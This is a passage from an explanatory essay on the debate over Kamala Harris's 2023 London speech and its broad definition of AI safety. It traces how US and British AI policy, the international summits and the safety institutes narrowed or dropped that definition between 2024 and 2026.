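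Harris did not propose any such law, and her definition of AI safety had a separate phrase for danger to everyone, so an official using it could still tell the two kinds of threat apart. Stretching the word "safety" is probably the more serious problem, because governments were using it to name institutes and write their instructions. If an institute can meet its duty by working on labels for synthetic images, its staff may never study loss of control.

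Other people also stretched the word "existential". In a separate online discussion of how AI safety had become mixed up with other causes, one participant mostly blamed people who worried about extinction. The participant said they had deliberately blurred the two kinds of harm to win support on the political left, and that safety staff at OpenAI had blurred extinction with damage to the company's brand to gain influence. Another participant offered a more innocent explanation, that researchers cannot safely experiment with human extinction, so they study a small, present-day version of the problem and describe it as a step towards the larger one. Both accounts may be true of different people, but neither participant offered more than examples.

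The main reply to the complaint is political. One forum user suggested that Harris might take existential risk seriously but still talk about existing problems because that makes it easier to build support for regulation. Another thought that a politician who wanted rules against algorithmic bias would be more willing to accept rules on AI in general. This reasoning is plausible, since a voter who has never thought about uncontrolled AI may well know somebody who has fought an insurer, and a campaign that includes unions, civil rights groups and parents can bring more votes than one made up of worried scientists. Biden's executive order shows what such a coalition can support.

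But a coalition tends to win the rules that most of its members want. Bengio, Russell and their co-signatories asked governments to do the following:

- make developers register any model above a certain level of capability
- require independent audits of the most advanced models
- set "red lines" that would oblige a developer to shut a system down at once, including every copy

The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Independent audits would appeal to both camps, as would tracking AI incidents, which the scientists also recommended. Compulsory registration and emergency shutdown would do almost nothing for the people in Harris's four examples, so those people's advocates would have little reason to insist on these measures if a bill met opposition. A broad coalition can therefore win stronger rules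 on AI without winning the ones that matter most for preventing extinction. The reply is still sound where both camps want the same rule, which happens often enough that people who fear extinction would be unwise to give up the alliance over the word "existential".

### A conservative who put extinction first

Angus Colwell, who shared much of the forum critics' concern, wrote the sharpest criticism in the conservative press. The day after the speech, the Spectator, a British conservative magazine, published his *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI*, which The Spectator Australia (2023) also carried. He called the speech "14 minutes of waffle" and said that Harris had fallen back on the language of civil rights because she was comfortable with it. "Not everything is about civil rights", he wrote, adding that sometimes the issue was that badly programmed technology might kill everyone.

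Colwell conceded that Harris had acknowledged this danger but said she had not done so explicitly, although she had referred to threats to "the very existence of humanity". He also complained that she had said nothing about AI being good for democracy. She gave no example, but she did describe a future in which AI advanced human rights and democracies became stronger.

Colwell had a better argument about Harris's four examples. He said that people already lose their health cover by accident, go to prison for crimes they did not commit and believe false things, all without AI. He thought AI was meant to make up for human error, whereas Harris seemed to think it would create errors out of nothing. This is a fair challenge, because she compared AI with a world in which nothing goes wrong. It is more useful to compare the software with the clerk, detective or insurance doctor whose work it replaces.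 Insurers, for example, were already refusing valid claims before they had algorithms.

Software can still make an old problem worse. A programming error like those in Tennessee's benefits system can affect everyone in the same position across a state, while a careless clerk misjudges only the cases he or she handles. People may also trust a computer's answer more than a colleague's. Whether AI increases or reduces the total number of mistakes therefore depends on the system and how well people check it. Colwell was right that Harris had not shown that AI increases mistakes, but he offered no evidence that it reduces them.

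He also predicted that AI would become a partisan issue. He put Musk, Dominic Cummings, who had been Boris Johnson's chief adviser, and "the tech-y right" in one camp, which thought AI might kill everybody. He put Harris and Nick Clegg of Meta in the other, which he said saw talk of extinction as a cover for the real problem of bias. Harris had not said that about extinction. The prediction about the right did not hold up well either. According to Transformer, Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, in the same week as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Andreessen dismissed the fears of extinction that Musk had voiced for years.

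### Republicans on Harris and on regulation

American Republicans paid less attention to the speech's argument. The Washington Examiner (2023), a conservative publication, reported that they had criticised the speech, but its evidence was clips the Republican National Committee had shared online. In one, Harris asked whether disinformation was not existential for democracy. In another, she said that AI had immense benefits and could help fight the climate crisis. The committee repeated her words with exclamation marks and gave no reason for objecting to them, so it was presumably mocking her.

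The rest of the Examiner's report discussed what the trip could mean for Harris's career. In a September poll by Monmouth University, 36% of respondents approved of her and 56% disapproved, up from 53% in March. A pollster at Suffolk University told the newspaper that the visit could help her unless she made a serious gaffe. AI was also an easier subject for her than her other responsibilities, which included migration, abortion and voting rights, and it gave Republicans less to attack.

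Some conservative coverage was not critical. The Washington Times (2023) presented the speech as a statement that the United States would lead in setting international rules for AI. It mentioned cyberattacks, the military declaration and Harris's call for legislation, but did not discuss whether losing a health plan could be existential.

By the following summer the conservative case was mostly about regulation and innovation. RealClearMarkets' *Kamala Harris Should Seize the Moment, Embrace AI* (2024) complained that Harris had spoken mainly about the technology's risks, and called the London speech "a generally dark assessment". She did spend about twice as many words on threats as on benefits, but she ended with the benefits, in the passage that the Republican committee had mocked for its enthusiasm.

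In their platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which they called dangerous and an obstacle to innovation, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The New York Review of Books reported that Horowitz said Trump had written those words himself, and that the firm Horowitz runs with Andreessen held two AI funds worth billions of dollars. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, thought demands for AI regulation might be a form of regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Some campaigners focused on AI's present harms were also suspicious of companies that warned about their own products, but they wanted more regulation, whereas Vance wanted less.

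None of these objections depends on how Harris defined AI safety. Someone who thinks regulation slows innovation will dislike a strict law on frontier models as much as one on biased algorithms. Samuel Hammond, an economist who wrote *The EA case for Trump 2024* for effective altruists, came closest to connecting Republican politics with her priorities. He argued that the Democratic Party was a coalition of interest groups that would focus AI policy on bias and discrimination and protect existing institutions from the changes that advanced AI would require. He cited as evidence the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he attributed to Harris.

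Hammond thought Republicans could respond more easily to a still mostly theoretical danger because they were guided more by ideas than by organised groups. He had served on the AI committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, and reported that its members took the risks of artificial general intelligence seriously. He was well placed to know what they said in meetings, but he was also trying to persuade sceptical readers to support Trump. His account of the Democrats also does not easily explain the executive order, which covered biological weapons as well as discrimination, even though no large interest group in the party had campaigned on such weapons.

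Not all Republican politicians opposed AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* reported in the summer of 2024 that many Republicans in Congress had sponsored bills on AI. It also cited a poll in which majorities of both parties preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The centre campaigns on extinction risk, so it had reason to stress this agreement, and voters who choose caution in a poll may not care much about it when they vote. Still, a Republican voter could dislike Harris and distrust her party's plans for regulation but want the government to be careful with AI.

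## Whether governments kept the wider definition of AI safety

Harris's administration had just over fourteen months after the speech to apply her definition. Its officials defined AI safety broadly when they described their aims and wrote rules for federal agencies, but more narrowly when they tested AI models.

### The US AI Safety Institute under Biden

In May 2024 the Commerce Department published a strategic vision for the institute that Harris had announced in London. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates American technical standards, describes the institute as working "across the spectrum of risks", from national security to individual rights. That phrase is very close to Harris's "full spectrum" and is probably the best sign that her wording influenced other officials. But they were also carrying out Biden's executive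 order, which already covered the same range of risks. The department based the vision on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Neither principle specifies how much time the institute's staff should spend on biased software and how much on weapons.

In practice, the US and British AI safety institutes' early tests mostly covered dangerous capabilities. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that autumn it joined its British counterpart in testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The testers examined what the model could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. They did not report on discrimination. This may have been because few other public bodies could test an unreleased model's knowledge of pathogens, while courts and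 civil rights agencies already dealt with discrimination. The standards agency that housed the US institute did address one of the present harms Harris had raised, in guidance on AI-generated content that covered sexual images made without consent.

### The rules on federal use of AI

Harris's present harms had a larger place in the rules on how federal agencies use AI. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued the final version on 28 March as Biden's budget director. It covered two kinds of AI:

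- "Safety-impacting" AI is a principal basis for decisions that could significantly affect human life or wellbeing, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Young included harassment, abuse and mental health here, as well as biological and chemical harms and the security of elections.
- "Rights-impacting" AI is a principal basis for decisions about a particular person or organisation that have a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to services such as healthcare.

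Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to introduce safeguards for both kinds of system or stop using them, although senior officials could grant waivers. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) gives some examples. Travellers could refuse facial recognition at an airport without losing their place in the queue. In federal healthcare, a person would check AI tools that supported important diagnoses. People affected by software that looked for benefit fraud could seek a remedy.

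Young's rules followed Harris's concerns more closely than her terminology. Harris had included threats to individuals in "AI safety", but Young listed rights and safety separately. Some uses, such as allocating care in public insurance, appear on both lists. Agencies had to guard against discrimination whether or not anyone considered it a safety problem.

The rules came from Biden's executive order, which had already required them, rather than from the speech. Officials released the draft on the day Harris spoke, so they must have written it beforehand. Harris publicised the rules in London and again when Young completed them. On the second occasion, she told reporters that American policies would "serve as a model for global action", according to Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024). She had used almost the same words at the embassy.

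The rules also exempted national security systems and software that only follows rules written by people. They did not bind state governments, but even if they had, the software exemption would probably have covered systems like those that cut off care in Tennessee and Arkansas.

### Vance in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He began by saying he would discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he recalled as the title of an earlier conference (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

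AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) took this as a derisive reference to a speech Harris had given at a summit. That is possible, since Harris was Vance's predecessor, but Sunak's agenda is the more obvious target. Vance was talking about the name of Sunak's conference and did not mention Harris there, and she made her best-known remarks at the embassy, not the summit.

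Vance rejected much of what both sides in the 2023 dispute had wanted. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and thought "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He was equally suspicious of action against misinformation, a threat Harris had called existential for democracy. He argued that protecting a child from a predator online was quite different from stopping adults from reading an opinion that their government considers misinformation. He wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias", by which he meant political slant, whereas Harris had been talking about software that makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

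However, Vance promised American workers "a seat at the table" in major decisions, which many campaigners on present harms had asked for. He also accepted near the end that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window", but added that "focus matters". So he and Harris disagreed partly about priorities, which her definition did not set.

### What survived in the federal rules

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced Young's rules. The new rules have a single category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. This combines the two categories from the Biden years, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. Agencies had a year to show that they were testing such systems, assessing their effects, monitoring them and offering people a prompt human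 review where appropriate.

The table compares the two sets of rules on uses of AI related to Harris's examples.

| Harris's example | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a health plan | Cover care in public insurance, insurance costs and eligibility for benefits | Cover the same uses |
| Deepfake threats | Cover copying a person's likeness or voice without consent | Include privacy in the general definition |
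| Wrongful imprisonment | Cover identifying suspects, facial recognition, bail and sentencing | Cover the same uses |
| Disinformation and democracy | Cover the integrity of elections and voting systems | Do not mention elections in the general definition |

Both sets of rules apply only to what agencies do themselves. They might stop an official from using somebody's likeness without permission, but they do nothing about an abusive partner or a foreign disinformation campaign.

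The new rules drop Young's definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination", but agencies must still consider unlawful discrimination and effects on civil rights when they assess a system. Much of the protection therefore survived the change of administration. The single category is slightly closer to Harris's idea of one spectrum than Young's two were, but Trump's officials did not call it AI safety.

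### A new name and remit for the American institute

The institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would test AI for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. Its new duties did not include individual rights, discrimination or the labelling of AI-generated content.

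The part of Harris's speech that best matches the centre's work is her brief mention of cyberattacks and biological weapons, her two examples of catastrophic threats. The match is surely a coincidence, because governments were worried about both well before she spoke. The word "demonstrable" may also limit work on catastrophe, because loss of control is difficult to demonstrate before it happens. Lutnick did not list loss of control, and he mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

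The government gained more access to unreleased models in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials examine their most advanced ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Lutnick's renamed centre coordinates the reviews, which cover cybersecurity, misuse and national security. Trump signed an executive order on AI in June, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and American leadership.

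The public could not see how the government would review frontier models under the June order. On 9 September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access. Harris's first definition of the institute's work had included partnerships with outside experts and civil society, which are harder to arrange if those groups cannot read the rules.

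On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), Trump told federal agencies the same day to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general. The name therefore does not limit the accord to machines cleverer than people. By early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

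The accord could fit either definition of AI safety. An auditor can check both whether a model discriminates and whether it helps people attack computer networks, so which definition applies will depend largely on the standards. Security is likely to come first, judging by the government's other work since 2025. Trump has acted on some present harms, most clearly by signing the 2025 law against deepfake abuse, but his administration has not treated them as part of AI safety.

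### Britain drops bias from its institute's work

Britain renamed its institute nearly four months before the United States renamed its own. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and have a new team on criminal misuse.

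Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's original plan, which included tests for bias and misinformation. Hogarth may have described his staff's priorities accurately, but in that case Sunak had promised something wider than they delivered.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave Parliament a fuller explanation in *AI Security Institute*. He said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a competition that funded ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He also cited a warning that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and said the institute would be critical to understanding this danger. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's work despite its new name.

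Kyle's division of labour is a reasonable alternative to Harris's definition, provided somebody does the other work. The National Physical Laboratory ran the tests that found a large racial gap in British police facial recognition, so a government does not need an AI safety institute to discover bias. But the laboratory was testing one tool that the police already used. The institute could examine general-purpose models before release, and another body without that access might find the same problems only after they had harmed people.

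Critics feared that the government was moving from safety to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had signed the civil society communique at Bletchley, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The government institute's new remit still went beyond catastrophes to include fraud and AI-made images of child abuse, present harms whose victims Harris might have included in her speech. Kyle had kept crimes in the remit but dropped unfair treatment by lawful users of AI, such as insurers and the police.

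Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle sounded very much like Vance, but he is unlikely to have changed the institute because of Vance's Paris speech. He announced the criminal misuse team and a partnership with Anthropic at the same time, and officials could hardly have arranged both in the three days after the speech. He may still have expected the new American government to like the changes.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

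The summits after Bletchley gave catastrophic risk less prominence, and the word "safety" disappeared from their titles. France held an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders had already put innovation and inclusion beside safety in their declaration. But the plans for action there, as at Bletchley, mostly concerned frontier models. In separate commitments, 16 companies promised to set limits on the severe risks they would accept from these models, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risks within those limits.

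The Paris declaration of February 2025 was closer to Harris's list of present harms. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, report that its signatories wanted to protect human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer rights, and to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed. They included China but not the United States or Britain.

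The two governments with the best-known AI safety institutes thus did not sign an agreement that covered many of the concerns Harris had wanted them to address. An unnamed White House official told Shivaram (2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*) that signing would be "inappropriate" before Trump had his own AI action plan. The British government objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. This is nearly the reverse of Harris's 2023 complaint, because Britain wanted more attention to security from a summit that covered social issues at length.

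By the Delhi summit in February 2026, the American delegation was promoting exports and "AI sovereignty", meaning each country's control over its own AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke about "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Harris had gone to London to ask other governments to adopt common rules modelled on American policy, while Kratsios wanted them to follow the United States as customers and partners.

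The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, initially came closer to covering the full spectrum of risks than most governments did. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, led the work. The first full edition, in January 2025, divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It grouped fake content that harms individuals with biological weapons, and bias with loss of control. The February 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier and no longer had a separate section on bias.

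The first report's wide scope does not show that Harris influenced it. Sunak had proposed the panel six days before she spoke, and scientists nominated by about 30 governments were likely to cover a range of concerns anyway.

### The foundations' $200 million

The private money Harris announced in London is difficult to trace. The White House said the ten foundations were forming a network to coordinate further grants, but gave no timetable and no figure for each foundation. It also left unclear how much of the money was new, so some may have come from grants the foundations had already planned.

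In October 2025, six of the original ten foundations (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) joined four others in Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects including democracy, work and education. Their interest in AI's effects on society evidently continued after Harris left office. That is a better sign for her agenda than the 2023 total, but it does not show what the first $200 million paid for or how much it achieved.

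### Harris after the speech

Harris repeated "existential to whom?" at the DealBook Summit four weeks after London, but she seems to have rarely used the argument after that. When she discussed AI as the Democratic candidate in 2024, she mainly argued that the United States should lead in it. In her convention speech that August, she promised that America would lead the world in space and AI, and that America, not China, would win the competition for the century. At a fundraiser in New York the next month, she said she would encourage AI while protecting consumers and investors. Leadership and consumer protection had both been themes of the London speech, but she no longer tried to redefine existential risk.

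On 9 March 2025, less than two months after leaving office, Harris spoke at HumanX, an AI industry conference. HumanX's *Center Stage Recaps* reports that she talked about misinformation, job losses and the public's distrust of AI. She called for retraining and for international rules like those for the sea and space, and again said that the country could have both innovation and safety. The summary does not mention existential threats of either kind. HumanX would probably have included her best-known argument about AI if she had repeated it at any length, though a conference organiser might leave out awkward remarks.

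Harris discussed AI and *107 Days*, her new memoir of the presidential campaign, in an October 2025 interview, Fortune's *Former Vice President Kamala Harris* (2025). She worried that most of the industry had little motivation to deal with AI's risks, and doubted that Congress could keep up with the technology. Without new laws, she added, the courts would have little basis for acting. She therefore put her hopes in consumers, and asked the executives in the audience to help parents and others understand AI's benefits and risks.

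In London, Harris asked Congress for legislation and other governments for common rules, and said that companies could not be left to themselves. By October 2025 she still distrusted the companies but had much less confidence in the government. This is understandable, since Congress had not passed the broad AI law she wanted and Trump had undone much of Biden's policy.

Parents who know the risks of a chatbot can stop their children from using it, but consumers have little power over the harms she described in London. The older man probably did not know what software his insurer used, the young father did not choose the police's facial recognition system, and the threatened woman was not a customer of the company that made the deepfake.
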